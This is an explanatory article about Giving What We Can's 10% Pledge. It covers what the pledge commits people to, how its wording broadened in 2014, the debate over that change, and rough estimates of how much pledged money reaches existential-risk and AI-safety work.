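# The Giving What We Can 10% Pledge: what it commits people to, how its wording changed, and whether pledgers keep it

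## What does a person promise by taking the 10% Pledge?

The 10% Pledge is a public promise to give at least a tenth of one's income, until retirement or for life, to the organisations that can use it most effectively to help others. The charity Giving What We Can (GWWC) has run the pledge since 2009, and more than 11,000 people have taken it, according to GWWC's *The 🔸10% Pledge*. The promise is not legally binding. Pledgers choose the recipients, work out how much they owe and report their own gifts.

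In 2009 the philosopher Toby Ord decided to give a large part of his income to effective charities. He soon set up Giving What We Can (GWWC) with his wife Bernadette Young and fellow Oxford philosopher William MacAskill to encourage others to do the same. It launched that December, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford-based charity receives more than $2.5 billion in pledges*. According to GWWC's *We're a global community giving part of our income*, Ord was inspired by ethicists such as Peter Singer, who argued in 1972 that people who can prevent great suffering with little sacrifice ought to do so, however far away the sufferers live. Ord also drew on the philosopher Thomas Pogge, who holds that rich countries help to keep poor ones poor through the global rules they uphold.

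Giving What We Can merged in 2016 with the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that supports the effective altruism movement. In *Our Mistakes*, Giving What We Can counts as an error how little staff time the pledge received over the next four years. It was later part of the Effective Ventures Foundation, the legal home of several effective altruism projects, until Giving What We Can (2024) announced that it had become a separate legal entity with its own charities in Britain and the United States.

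Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good, and to act on them. Its followers compare charities by how much good each does per dollar. They also compare cause areas, which are broad problems such as global health, animal welfare or catastrophic risk. GWWC was one of the movement's first organisations and concentrates on charitable giving.

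### The wording

People take the pledge by signing a three-sentence statement on Giving What We Can's web form, *Pledge to give*. They promise to give "at least 10% of what I earn" to "whichever organisations can most effectively ...", from a date they choose and "for the rest of my life or until the day I retire". Their stated reasons are that part of their income can do a significant amount of good and that they can live well enough on less. They also declare that they pledge "freely, openly, and sincerely".

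Ten per cent is a minimum, and signatories may enter a higher figure. Giving What We Can describes it in *What if I want to give more than 10% of my income?* as a balance between significant and achievable. Jews and Christians have long tithed, giving a tenth to charity or the church, and Muslims pay zakat, a comparable duty. The argument that people can afford to give a tenth rests on the world distribution of income. Someone with $47,000 a year after tax is among the world's richest 2%, according to Giving What We Can, and in most cases would still rank near the top after giving away a tenth.

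Giving a flat 10% reduces a nurse's wellbeing more than a banker's, because an extra dollar matters less to people the more they have. Critics within effective altruism have argued that the pledge therefore takes too much from people on modest pay and too little from the rich. GWWC conceded in 2017 that a more elaborate scheme would be fairer, but thought it would resemble a tax code, and preferred a promise that people can explain in a sentence. It also gave reasons for some people not to sign, including unstable work or health, heavy student debt, and relatives who depend on their money. People who cannot live well enough on a smaller income also cannot honestly sign the pledge, because one of its clauses says that they can.

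Pledgers may give their 10% to any recipient they sincerely believe offers the most effective way to improve the lives of others, according to Giving What We Can's *What organisations or charities ‘count’ towards a giving pledge?* GWWC applauds gifts made for other reasons, such as a personal connection, but regards counting them as contrary to the spirit of the pledge. If a pledger gives 6% of her income to a malaria charity she thinks is at least as effective as any other, and 4% to her old school out of gratitude, only the 6% counts.

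The pledge is this strict because charities differ in how much good they do. Giving What We Can says some can easily do 100 times as much good per dollar as others. If that is right, the choice of charity matters more than the size of the gift, because 1% of an income given to the better charity does ten times as much good as 10% given to the worse one.

Pledgers still have wide latitude in choosing where to give. The signed text refers to organisations that can most effectively use the money, whereas Giving What We Can's main pledge page refers to those "you believe" can. Under the second wording, an honest mistake does not break the pledge, and two people who disagree completely about what matters most can both keep it. Besides registered charities, Giving What We Can accepts lobbying groups, organisations awaiting registration, and individuals with a promising project. Until around the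 start of 2015, the text confined the money to helping people in developing countries, but pledgers may now choose any cause area.

Giving What We Can (GWWC) publishes the names of people who sign. In *Why are the names of pledged members made public?*, GWWC compares the list to a petition or a demonstration and says that openness helps pledgers stick to their commitments. People who object can ask to appear under a pseudonym or not at all. The list contains names but no private information, so readers can't tell from it who is keeping the pledge.

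### The working rules

The signed text leaves most practical questions open. GWWC answers them in a long FAQ and tells pledgers to follow the spirit of the pledge where a rule gives an odd result.

Income normally means gross salary, wages or self-employed earnings. In *Is the income Pledge based on pre-tax income or post-tax income?*, Giving What We Can recommends using pre-tax income for donors who get tax relief on their gifts and allows post-tax income for those who do not. Until it revised this guidance in 2017, it used pre-tax income for everyone. British pledgers who use pre-tax income may count Gift Aid, the basic-rate tax that a charity reclaims on a donation, towards their pledge. Someone with a salary of £40,000 can therefore meet the £4,000 pledge by paying £3,200, because the charity reclaims the other £800.

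Students and unemployed people do not have to give anything while they earn nothing. In 2017, GWWC held that the spirit of the pledge required them to give at least 1% of their spending money, meaning money for costs such as food, rent and travel, but not tuition fees. GWWC now calls the 1% conventional and says the pledge does not require it, in both *How do I calculate my pledge if I’m a student?* and *How do I calculate my pledge if I’m unemployed?*. Full-time parents and carers who pledge alone follow the guidance for the unemployed, according to GWWC's *How do I calculate my pledge if I’m a full-time parent*. Couples may instead pledge a share of their joint income, under GWWC's *Can I pledge with my partner as a couple?*, though one partner may pledge without the other.

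People with a regular income owe the full 10% even if they have a student loan or mortgage, according to Giving What We Can's *How does debt change my giving pledge*. People who work for charities also owe the full 10%, even if they left better-paid jobs to do so, according to the organization's *How does working at a nonprofit or charity change my pledge?*

GWWC treats the pledge as complete when a pledger retires, although many pledgers plan to keep giving for life. According to Giving What We Can's *How do I calculate my pledge if I'm retired?*, those who stop giving at retirement remain members. People who already draw a pension when they sign promise a tenth of their spending money instead.

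The tenth applies to lifetime income, according to Giving What We Can's *What is the Pledge?*, so no single year determines whether someone has kept the promise. In *How often should members donate?*, the organization lets pledgers give less in a hard year and make it up later, or combine several years' gifts for tax reasons. They may also pay into a donor-advised fund, an account from which the donor later directs grants to charities. Giving What We Can discourages letting a "donation debt" build up over many years.

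Suppose a student with $12,000 a year of spending money signs the pledge, then takes a job paying $50,000 and gets tax relief on her gifts. In her second year of work she gives nothing because she is buying a flat, and she makes up the missed donations over the next two years.

| Year | Situation | Owed for the year | Given | Still owing at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Student | $0 (by custom, $120) | $120 | $0 |
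| 2 | Working | $5,000 | $5,000 | $0 |
| 3 | Working, skips a year | $5,000 | $0 | $5,000 |
| 4 | Working, catching up | $5,000 | $7,500 | $2,500 |
| 5 | Working, catching up | $5,000 | $7,500 | $0 |

Over four working years she earns $200,000, owes $20,000 and gives $20,000, leaving aside the $120 from her student year. She has kept the pledge, even though she gave nothing in year 3. If her gifts earned no tax relief, she could base the pledge on her take-home pay instead. If that were $40,000, she would owe $4,000 a year.

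A tenth of income is a small commitment for someone who lives mainly on assets. According to Giving What We Can's *How do I upgrade my existing pledge to include wealth?*, pledgers have been able to add a share of their wealth to the pledge since November 2023. Those who do give either the share of income or the share of wealth each year, whichever is greater. The minimum on the sign-up form is 1% of wealth, and GWWC suggests 2.5%.

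Wealth here means roughly whatever the owner could turn into cash. Giving What We Can's *What is “wealth” and how can I include it in my pledge?* includes savings, retirement accounts, shares, houses and vehicles, but excludes stock options, inaccessible trust funds and pensions that the holder cannot sell. In its example, a pledger with an income of $50,000 and wealth of $400,000 gives 2.5% of the wealth, or $10,000, because that is more than a tenth of the income, or $5,000. If the pledger's wealth were $100,000, 2.5% of it would be $2,500, so the pledger would give the $5,000.

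The wealth figure exceeds 10% of income once assets are more than four times annual income at the suggested rate, or ten times at the 1% minimum. Giving What We Can had the top few per cent of the world's wealth holders in mind, but an older homeowner in a rich country can pass four times income without feeling especially wealthy. In its advice to the unemployed, Giving What We Can describes the wealth option as a lifetime commitment that continues beyond retirement, but its *Is a 🔸10% Pledge with wealth a lifetime commitment?* lets the pledger choose whether to make it one.

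### Leaving the pledge

The pledge is not legally binding, and Giving What We Can leaves enforcement to the pledger's conscience. Pledgers can resign by filling in one online form, and they may rejoin later. When someone resigns, the organization ends the pledge and removes their name from its list, but it does not cancel their recurring donations (*How can I resign or unpledge for my pledge?*).

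GWWC nonetheless wants people to treat the pledge as an oath, and in *How permanent is a giving pledge?* it compares the pledge to marriage. People marry with firm intent, plan their lives around the promise and make it difficult to back out. They know that things may still change so drastically that they part, but convenience is not a good enough reason to leave.

GWWC named two acceptable grounds for withdrawal in 2017 and still accepts both. One is hardship so severe that a pledger cannot give the promised amount and still maintain a reasonable quality of life for their household. The other is a chance to do more good. GWWC gives the example of a pledger who wants to found a nonprofit that will take all their money. It considers withdrawal reasonable if the pledger has good reason to think the nonprofit will do significantly more good than the donations, cannot do both, and could not make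 up the missed donations within a couple of years.

Neither ground appears in the text that people sign, and some effective altruists consider this a serious fault. Friends can hardly hold a pledger to a public promise if they do not know whether a pay cut would excuse them, or only a grave illness. Defenders reply that listing every exception would turn the pledge into a contract, too long for a certificate and too daunting for most people, and that an explicit way out would tempt people to use it in borderline cases. Wedding vows rarely list grounds for divorce either, but divorce is visible and expensive, while a pledger who quietly stops giving may lose nothing, since income and donations are private by default. Pledgers who want firmer terms can write down their own conditions for leaving and share them with people they trust.

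GWWC recommends the Trial Pledge to anyone who thinks a pledge must hold under all circumstances. It is a promise to give at least 1% of income for a limited period, which the donor can renew. People who take the Further Pledge promise to give everything they earn above an allowance they set for themselves. Businesses that take the Company Pledge promise to give at least 10% of their profits.

### Recruitment drives

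In 2017, when GWWC was promoting the pledge through drives, critics objected that if taking the pledge is like getting married, a campaign to get people to do it quickly seemed inappropriate. One suggestion was to recruit for Try Giving, the forerunner of the Trial Pledge. People suited to the full commitment would move on to it in their own time, and the rest would learn that it was too much for them before making a promise they might break.

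GWWC accepted much of this. It admits that between 2014 and 2017 it encouraged student groups to hold pledge drives, and that some people signed at a young age without thinking seriously about what a long-term commitment would involve. It has since rewritten its website and campaign materials to present the pledge as a career-long commitment that needs careful consideration, and begun steering people with uncertain finances towards Try Giving.

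Giving What We Can (GWWC) still recruits students. Its *Student pledge* invites them to turn their "future income into outcomes" and tells them that they will probably graduate into the richest few per cent of people alive. A student who signs owes nothing at the time but commits a share of about forty years' pay, an amount nobody can yet predict. GWWC advises hesitant people that signing, with the option of resigning later, is usually better than never signing, and that those who are very unsure should start with a Trial Pledge. The advice to sign despite some doubt is hard to reconcile with a pledge that people should take "with every expectation of keeping it". It is easier to defend on its results, since someone who resigns after giving for ten years has still donated a tenth of their income over that time.

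## How did a pledge against poverty become open to any cause?

For its first five years, the pledge was a promise to help people in poor countries. GWWC dropped that restriction in December 2014, after a consultation in which the members who responded split about evenly. At the time, GWWC planned to continue its own work against poverty. It now recommends charities in three cause areas.

### Five versions of the text

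For *GWWC Pledge History* (2023), the blogger Jeff Kaufman, whose wife had been GWWC's president, searched the Internet Archive's copies of GWWC's website and found five versions of the pledge. Where the table gives a range of dates, the new wording appeared sometime within that range.

| When the wording appeared | Phrase that changed | What it newly allowed |
|---|---|---|
| By 26 July 2011 | "fight poverty in developing countries" | (earliest saved version) |
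| 8 February to 3 June 2014 | "help people in developing countries, now and in the years to come" | Any kind of help to people in developing countries, including people not yet born |
| 27 November 2014 to 7 January 2015 | "improve the lives of others" | Help to anyone, anywhere, including animals |
| 7 to 19 September 2020 | "from now until", then a blank; "I shall give", then a blank | One text for pledges of different lengths and amounts |
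| 8 to 13 February 2022 | "from", then a blank | A start date in the future or the past |

The first revision of 2014 also changed how long the promise lasts. The 2011 pledge ran "from today until the day I retire", while the revised one ran "for the rest of my life or until the day I retire". GWWC also replaced "without regret" with "sincerely", which is an improvement because people know when they sign whether they are sincere, but can't know whether they will regret it.

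GWWC told Kaufman that it added the blanks in 2020 so that a single text could replace several variants. The blank added in 2022 suits people who want to start giving later or backdate the pledge to cover income they have already earned. The full pledge still had a minimum of 10%, but the standard text no longer included the figure. A doctor who commented on *GWWC Pledge History* regretted this, recalling the pride of taking the Hippocratic oath and the comradeship of people who all swear to the same words.

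### Existential risk before and after the change

Donors worried about existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, could take the pledge before the end of 2014, because a revision earlier that year had already admitted them. Kaufman points out that once the text referred to helping people instead of fighting poverty, it covered charities that save lives without making anyone less poor, and projects that take a long time to produce benefits. It also covered work on existential risk, if the donor thought this was the best use of the money counting only the benefit to people in developing countries.

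That condition allows more causes than it seems to, because more than four-fifths of the world's people live in developing countries. If a donor hopes to save lives by preventing a global catastrophe, counting only the people in those countries lowers the number by less than a fifth. GWWC gave the example of a donor who believes that biological terrorism is the biggest risk facing the poor. Such a donor could give the whole tenth to an organisation working against it.

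GWWC intended the words "now and in the years to come" to include future people, but many readers missed this. One thought the phrase referred to donations in future years, and was surprised to learn that some members gave to the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre that studied catastrophic risks. Another had refused to sign unless GWWC broadened the pledge. This person began to consider signing the old version after learning that donations to reduce existential risk already counted, and leaned towards keeping the wording unchanged. Readers of Kaufman's post still disagreed about the phrase in 2023.

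GWWC may have been flexible about causes even before the first revision. One commenter said in 2014 that it had accepted gifts to existential-risk charities since at least 2011, when the text still specified fighting poverty. Someone replying on GWWC's behalf said that members could give anywhere that fitted a sincere interpretation of the pledge, and that few used this freedom. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the dangers of advanced AI, ranked 42nd in a list of 43 charities ordered by how much members had given.

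GWWC therefore expected the second revision to make little difference to people who wanted to safeguard the future. This was correct as far as the rules went. But a commenter addressed as Paul thought the existing interpretation was a stretch for donors who care mainly about the very distant future, when "developing countries" may no longer mean anything. Paul argued that an ordinary listener would never understand the phrase that way, and that many would regard it as a deliberate misrepresentation. After the second revision, these donors no longer had to defend that interpretation.

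The revision most clearly benefited donors who wanted to help animals, because the old wording covered only "people in developing countries". It also removed the geographical restriction, so a British donor could count a gift to a British cause if she sincerely believed that no other gift would do more good. GWWC thought such a belief would rarely be correct, because money usually does much more good among the very poor.

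### The case for a broader pledge

Michelle Hutchinson of GWWC put the proposal to the effective altruism movement on 22 October 2014, in *Should Giving What We Can change its Pledge?* She wrote that the staff and trustees were all inclined to go ahead and asked readers whether the change would lead them to join.

Part of the case was timing. Peter Singer and William MacAskill were each about to publish a book on effective altruism, and Hutchinson expected the movement to become better known. She worried that people would adopt the name without changing what they did. A standard minimum of giving 10% of income to the most effective charities would guard against that, and would be more persuasive if many people publicly did it together. For that to work, most people in the movement had to be able to sign the pledge.

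She also argued that separate pledges for separate causes would push donors to commit to one cause and exclude the rest. Someone might begin by giving to fight poverty and later conclude that ending factory farming would do more good. Under the old text they would have to leave, even though they would still be giving a tenth of their income to the best charities they could find.

The second argument is stronger, because the pledge lasts for a whole career and estimates of what charities achieve can change a great deal in five years. One commenter recalled that in 2009 it seemed possible to save a life for about $500, and that GiveWell, which evaluates charities, had since raised its estimate roughly tenfold. The commenter took this as a reason not to make any lifelong pledge, and it is at least a reason not to name a cause in such a pledge.

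Several people replied that the restriction had kept them from signing. One couple had planned to start a local GWWC chapter, but decided on a general effective altruism group instead when they found that GWWC fixed in advance which cause the money must go to.

### The alternatives GWWC rejected

GWWC considered letting another organisation run a cause-neutral pledge. Effective Altruism Outreach, a sister project, was the main candidate. Hutchinson objected that it would have to rebuild GWWC's donation records, newsletters and membership system, and would lack the credibility GWWC had built over several years. One critic replied that the infrastructure was mostly computer code, which GWWC could share, and that existing members could not lend credibility to a new pledge because they had taken a different one. Hutchinson was willing to share the code, but said that much of GWWC's success came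 from having a staff member who got to know prospective members and helped them towards joining.

Another candidate was the EA Donation Registry, a website volunteers had set up that year where people could declare plans to give any amount to any cause. Hutchinson thought it was useful for committed effective altruists who wanted to compare notes, but she doubted that such a flexible tool could unite people around one promise.

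GWWC could also have offered the old and new pledges side by side, but Hutchinson thought two such similar texts would confuse people. Making the second pledge hard to find on the website would reduce the confusion, but people take the pledge partly to be counted in public, and a hidden pledge would not serve that purpose. GWWC had already tried a second pledge at the request of supporters. This was "Give More Tomorrow", a promise to start donating after a pay rise or on getting a first job. Psychological research suggested that promises about future income work well, but hardly anyone took the pledge, and Hutchinson reported that it seemed only to cause confusion.

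Hutchinson tried to reassure people who had joined because of poverty, writing that GWWC's "mission, vision, values and branding would remain the same". GWWC planned to keep evaluating only charities that work on global poverty, a category it extended to include climate change. It would have a page referring donors interested in animals to Animal Charity Evaluators, which evaluates animal charities roughly as GiveWell evaluates global health charities.

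### The objections

GWWC had already asked its members for their views through a Facebook group and mailing lists, and the replies were about evenly divided. Hutchinson found this encouraging because she expected opponents to be more likely to write in. Some commenters suspected that opponents were less likely to reply, because people find it awkward to disagree with an organisation they like. The replies also came only from people who had accepted the old wording, so GWWC could not tell from them how many others it had put off.

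A commenter whom Hutchinson addressed as Gregory made the most developed case against the change, on 23 October. Almost every morally serious person, Gregory argued, agrees that giving a lot of money to people in desperate poverty is good, but far fewer would say the same of giving to animal welfare or existential risk. Gregory valued GWWC because it introduced newcomers to careful thinking about charity through a cause they already cared about, and because it kept effective altruists in contact with people who did not accept all their ideas. Without those people, Gregory feared, effective altruists would become insular and overconfident. Gregory thought the change put these benefits at risk, along with the millions of pounds that GWWC was directing to good causes.

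Gregory also doubted that GWWC could welcome every kind of donor and keep its focus on poverty. GWWC's slogan invited people to join the fight against global poverty, and its website never mentioned animal suffering. In Gregory's view, either the mission would be "incrementally hollowed out" to make other donors feel welcome, or GWWC would keep it as a facade while insiders privately thought other causes mattered more. Gregory preferred a separate cause-neutral pledge, or even no cause-neutral pledge at all.

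Hutchinson answered that GWWC could urge people to fight poverty without requiring them to promise to do only that. Members who gave to the Future of Humanity Institute had not distracted GWWC from poverty so far, and she expected new members with other priorities to care about it too. This reply relied on there being few such members. Another GWWC member predicted that if there were many, GWWC would come under pressure to research the causes they supported, since it would make little sense to study only one area when much of the membership was giving elsewhere.

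The same member complained that under the new wording a philosophical argument could justify any gift. Evangelical Christians could pledge a tenth to their churches, sincerely believing that nothing helps people more. A supporter of the change pointed out that the old text had a similar weakness, because people can hold equally strange beliefs about how to help the poor. But the old text at least limited who the gift was meant to help.

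Another worry was that the new pledge would raise little extra money for charity. Many of the people offering to sign it seemed to be saying that they would go on giving exactly as before. Signing them up would make them feel included, but a vaguer message might put off newcomers who would have started giving because of the pledge. Hutchinson agreed that the direct benefit from such people was probably small, but she wanted them to join so that giving 10% would look normal for an effective altruist. Another commenter argued that a person already giving to reduce existential risk might be more likely to continue after making a public promise. If so, the extra money would arrive in later years, and comparing donations just before and just after signing would not show it.

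### The decision

GWWC quietly adopted the new wording in early December 2014, about six weeks after the forum post. None of the ten posts its blog lists from 27 November to 23 December mentions the change in its title. In its review of the year, Giving What We Can (2014) reported in one sentence that it had "amended the wording of the pledge new members will be taking". It ended the review by saying it looked forward to more progress towards eradicating extreme poverty.

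Existing members did not have to do anything. Hutchinson had promised that they could keep their original pledge or switch to the new one, and GWWC applied the new text only to people who joined afterwards.

Few people joined to support other causes. By GWWC's count, about 14 of those who joined in December and January said they meant to give to something other than poverty. In the same two months, 83 people joined after responding to a New Year pledge event on Facebook, and most of them had probably never heard of the change.

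### What became of the focus on poverty

At first GWWC kept its word. *Our recommended charities for the year*, published on 5 December 2014, listed the same four charities as before. One distributed mosquito nets, two treated parasitic worms and one added nutrients to food.

Eighteen months after writing that GWWC was about ending extreme poverty, Hutchinson (2016) called it "fundamentally cause neutral" in *Giving What We Can is Cause Neutral*, published in April 2016. She defined cause neutrality as choosing whom to help by how much one can help them, without regard to personal connections. She now described GWWC's aim as making it normal for people in developed countries to give at least 10% to the organisations they think most effective. Its website and talks were still mostly about poverty, and its recommended charities still worked in global health.

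GWWC later changed its recommendations. *Announcing GWWC's new giving recommendations* listed 12 funds and 14 charities, divided among human wellbeing, animal welfare and "creating a better future". GWWC relied on five outside evaluators, including GiveWell, Animal Charity Evaluators and Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors on catastrophic risks. *New recommendations and cause area funds* (2023) introduced GWWC's own funds, for donors who want to support a cause area without choosing between charities.

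*GWWC's 2025 Charity Recommendations* lists six entries under global health and wellbeing, two under animal welfare and two under global catastrophic risks. GWWC's website now presents the three areas side by side, and donors can choose GWWC's "All Causes Bundle", which splits a gift among its three funds.

GWWC therefore did not keep to the plan it described in 2014. It changed its mission and branding, and it no longer limits its recommendations to poverty. Hutchinson had not said how long the plan would hold, but members who relied on it to keep GWWC a poverty organisation had reason to feel let down. Gregory was right that a cause-neutral pledge and a poverty charity would be hard to combine for long. There is less sign of the facade that Gregory feared, since GWWC said openly in 2016 that it was cause-neutral, and global health still accounts for more than half of its recommendations.

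It is less clear whether the new wording caused the shift. The Centre for Effective Altruism already worked across causes when GWWC merged with it, so GWWC might have broadened its work even with the old pledge. GWWC had 644 members during the consultation, a small fraction of today's number, so the change did not stop outsiders from joining. Nobody knows how many people would have signed a pledge that still named poverty, or whether they would have been the sceptical newcomers Gregory wanted to keep.

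### A new name

On 1 July 2024, GWWC changed the promise's name from the Giving What We Can Pledge to the 10% Pledge. *We're renaming the Giving What We Can Pledge* (2024) says that people kept getting the old name wrong or confusing it with the Giving Pledge, a separate promise for billionaires. The pledge's terms and the organisation's name stayed the same.

GWWC also wanted to let other charities offer the pledge on their own websites, which was awkward while the pledge carried GWWC's name. One of the first partners was Animal Advocacy Careers, which helps people find work in animal advocacy. Under the wording GWWC used until December 2014, Animal Advocacy Careers' supporters could not have counted gifts to animal charities toward the pledge.

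## How much of the pledged money goes to existential risk and AI safety?

From 2020 to 2022, pledgers gave roughly $3 million to $6 million a year to "creating a better future", the category in which GWWC then counted gifts to reduce existential risk. Probably more than half of that money went to AI safety, meaning research and policy work intended to keep advanced AI from causing a disaster. GWWC's categories do not provide an exact figure because they group AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

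### How pledgers can fund this work

Pledgers can give directly to any organisation or person working on these risks, but GWWC advises most of them to use a fund so that specialists choose the grants. Specialist knowledge is more valuable in this field, according to Giving What We Can's *Risks and Resilience Fund*, because the field changes quickly and its results are harder to measure than those of other causes. GWWC therefore recommends no individual charities in this area, though its donation platform lists several.

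GWWC created its own Risks and Resilience Fund in November 2023. It takes what GWWC calls a "hits-based" approach, accepting that many grants will achieve little in the hope that a few achieve a great deal. Until 2026 it passed its money on to two other funds:

- The Long-Term Future Fund concentrated on AI. It belonged to EA Funds, a grantmaker within the effective altruism movement. One grant paid $6,000 for a month's review of research on how AI models learn from examples in their instructions. Another paid $62,150 for tests of "debate", a technique in which AI systems argue against each other to help people judge their answers.
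- The Emerging Challenges Fund, run by Longview Philanthropy, covered advanced AI, engineered pathogens and nuclear weapons. In 2024 it gave $733,000 to six European civil society organisations working on the EU's AI Act, and $210,000 to a group promoting non-nuclear deterrence.

Both funds are closing. Longview Philanthropy decided that its strength lay in advising major donors and that running a public fund well took too much time, according to its *Emerging Challenges Fund*. The managers of the Long-Term Future Fund wanted to step back, and they wrote in *Closing the LTFF* that they thought it right to close the fund because donors had trusted them to use the money as intended. In August 2026 EA Funds opened a Transformative AI Fund with a new team. EA Funds announced that it mainly supports technical AI safety and AI governance, and for now will support work on biosecurity or nuclear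 weapons only where that overlaps with AI.

The two closing funds were the only outside funds that GWWC recommended for reducing catastrophic risks. According to Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*, GWWC approached eight possible replacements in 2026 and found one ready for evaluation, Longview's Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund. GWWC aimed to have the results by December, and it plans to evaluate the Transformative AI Fund and others in early 2027.

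Money that reached the Risks and Resilience Fund before October 2026 goes to the last grant rounds of the two old funds. GWWC may send part of the money received since then to the nuclear fund, and will hold the rest until it finishes the 2027 evaluations. If none of the candidates is good enough, GWWC's researchers expect to choose grants themselves after consulting experts.

For now, the Risks and Resilience Fund is therefore a poor fit for a pledger who cares mainly about AI. A gift made now may fund work on nuclear weapons or go unspent for several months. GWWC suggests other options to donors who want faster grants or have a particular view of the risks, including the Transformative AI Fund and Founders Pledge's Global Catastrophic Risks Fund. GWWC lists these two funds without recommending them because it has not evaluated them, but gifts to either still count towards the pledge.

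The Risks and Resilience Fund is also small. Its 2025 grants total about $897,000, £240,000 and €71,000, or very roughly $1.3 million, and that money came from all its donors, not only pledgers.

### What GWWC says about AI

GWWC has grown more emphatic about AI. Its *April news* (2025) called AI safety and governance "a cause area worth considering", but said direct work and lobbying were also important and reminded readers that malaria kills around 600,000 people a year. By the second half of 2026, GWWC's *Effective Altruism Funds* described the Transformative AI Fund's subject as "one of the problems we consider most pressing". "Unsafe AI" is the first danger listed in GWWC's *You can help reduce the greatest risks to humanity*, an appeal for the Risks and Resilience Fund.

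GWWC does not rank AI above malaria or factory farming. Michael Townsend, then one of its researchers, wrote that he would probably give all his own donations to the Risks and Resilience Fund, but he thought GWWC's recommendations should also serve donors with other values. He would have suggested an equal split among GWWC's three cause areas to a donor who had no preference and wanted GWWC to choose.

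### Where pledgers' money went

GWWC has sorted donations by cause in each of its last three evaluations. For 2020 to 2022, it published separate figures for pledgers and for other donors who gave through its platform.

| Cause area, 2020–2022 | Pledge donations | Other donations |
|---|---|---|
| Human wellbeing | 65% | 43% |
| Multiple or unknown | 17% | 29% |
| "Creating a better future" | 11% | 15% |
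| Animal welfare | 7% | 13% |

GWWC classified only charities and funds for which it had recorded more than $500,000 in donations over the three years. Many AI safety projects are small. If pledgers gave a total of $100,000 to an AI safety research group in that period, the money did not count towards the 11%. Small charities in other fields were also left out, so it is hard to say whether the 11% is too low or too high.

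Some of the "multiple or unknown" money may also have gone to existential risk. *My impact assessment of Giving What We Can* leaves that category out and divides the 11% by the remaining 83%, which gives 13.3%.

*Giving What We Can's 2023–2024 Impact Evaluation* (Whitfield, 2025) used a broader method for the next two years. Whitfield, a GWWC researcher, classified the 100 organisations that had received the most from pledgers, which accounted for 78% of the money, and used a random sample of 30 smaller recipients to represent the other 22%. About 45% of pledge donations went to global health and wellbeing. The other 55% went to catastrophic risk, animal welfare, climate change, efforts to spread effective giving and effective altruism, and anything that fitted none of these categories.

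GWWC classified pledge giving again for 2025, but *GWWC's 2025 impact evaluation (executive summary)* (Whitfield and Giving What We Can, 2026) does not give the share that went to each cause. It refers readers to a separate spreadsheet of recipients for that breakdown.

### Why the figures are hard to compare

The change of method could account for part of the fall from 65% to 45%, though some of the move away from global poverty may be real. The earlier method had a cut-off of $500,000, which favours causes with large, popular charities, and global health has several. The later method also counted small recipients.

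GWWC also replaced the category "creating a better future" with "reducing global catastrophic risks". Townsend explained that the new name was meant to include donors who fear a catastrophe in the next few decades as well as those who want to protect future generations. The old name was broad enough to include climate change, which Whitfield counted separately. A lower share for catastrophic risk in the later figures would therefore not prove that pledgers had lost interest in AI.

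Whitfield also left out some of the largest donors, and a few such donors can change the results substantially. The ten largest pledge donors gave 27% of all the pledge money that GWWC recorded in 2020 to 2022. If catastrophic risk receives 11% of everyone else's donations, adding one donor who gives 5% as much as all the others combined, entirely to AI safety, would raise the share to about 15%. Among donors without a pledge, Whitfield excluded a single $10 million gift to the Giving Green Fund, which supports climate work, and noted that including it would have changed the results dramatically.

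GWWC also can't see which charities will eventually receive the money pledgers put into donor-advised funds. Whitfield left these gifts out and assumed they would be divided among causes in the same way as the rest. If pledgers worried about AI use these funds more than others do, AI safety receives more than the figures show.

Catastrophic risk covers more than AI safety, so even an exact figure for it would not show how much went to AI safety. A pledger who gave to the Emerging Challenges Fund could have paid for lobbying on the AI Act, nuclear diplomacy or both. Someone asked on the Effective Altruism Forum how the 2020 to 2022 money was divided within "creating a better future", and was told that it probably went mostly to AI, judging by the organisations that received it. This is a guess, but a plausible one, since the Long-Term Future Fund concentrated on AI and the AI Act grants alone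 made up more than half of the roughly $1.3 million in grants that the Emerging Challenges Fund listed for 2024.

### A rough yearly amount

The 11% share for 2020 to 2022 is the best starting point, because GWWC also published the total that pledgers gave in those years. The totals below come from the spreadsheet behind GWWC's *2020–2022 impact evaluation* (2023) and are in 2022 dollars. Recorded donations are those that pledgers made through GWWC's platform or reported to it. GWWC estimated from a survey that pledgers gave 1.27 times as much as it had recorded.

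| Step | Without the ten largest donors | All pledgers |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded pledge donations, 2020–2022 | $78.7 million | $108.4 million |
| Average per year | $26.2 million | $36.1 million |
| 11% of that | $2.9 million | $4.0 million |
| Including unrecorded gifts (× 1.27) | $3.7 million | $5.0 million |
| The same, with a share of 13.3% | $4.4 million | $6.1 million |

This gives a range of about $3 million to $6 million a year. If just over half went to AI safety, that is at least $1.5 million a year at the low end and $3 million at the high end. The calculation assumes that small recipients, unrecorded gifts and the largest donors followed the same pattern as the money GWWC classified. Any of these assumptions could be wrong. The one about the ten largest donors matters most, because their choices could change the total by millions.

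The amount may well have changed since. In 2023 and 2024 the top 100 recipients got $49.3 million, or 77.8% of the pledge money that Whitfield could classify, which implies a total of about $63 million, or $32 million a year. At the old share of 11%, "creating a better future" would have received $3.5 million a year. But global health's share was 20 percentage points lower than before, so catastrophic risk's share may have risen. It could have received at most 55% of the total, or about $17 million a year, and the real figure must be well below that because animal welfare and climate charities also received money.

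The old 11% share can't reliably be applied to the more than $80 million a year that GWWC now records, because that total includes gifts from people who have not pledged and the share may have changed.

### Did the 2014 change make a difference?

Pledgers give far more to existential risk and AI safety than they did when GWWC changed the pledge's wording. In 2014 few members supported causes other than poverty, and the AI safety charity MIRI was near the bottom of GWWC's list of recipients. From 2020 to 2022, the wider category that includes AI safety received about a ninth of the pledge donations that GWWC classified.

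The new wording did not necessarily cause the increase. GWWC already accepted such gifts under the old text, so the change mattered mainly if it persuaded more people to sign and they then gave more than they otherwise would have. AI also became a much bigger concern within effective altruism, and donors gained new ways to support work on it, such as the Emerging Challenges Fund in 2022, so giving to AI safety would probably have grown under the old wording too.

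To measure the effect of the new wording, GWWC would have needed to offer the old and new pledges to similar people in the same years. But everyone who joined after the change got the new pledge. People who joined earlier are a poor comparison because they joined an organisation devoted to fighting poverty and could later switch to the new pledge.

Donors who never pledged gave a slightly larger share to "creating a better future" than pledgers did, 15% against 11%, although no pledge wording applied to them. This is at most weak evidence that the pledge does little to steer people towards existential risk, because people who pledge may differ from other donors in many ways, and GWWC could not assign 29% of the other donors' money to a single cause.

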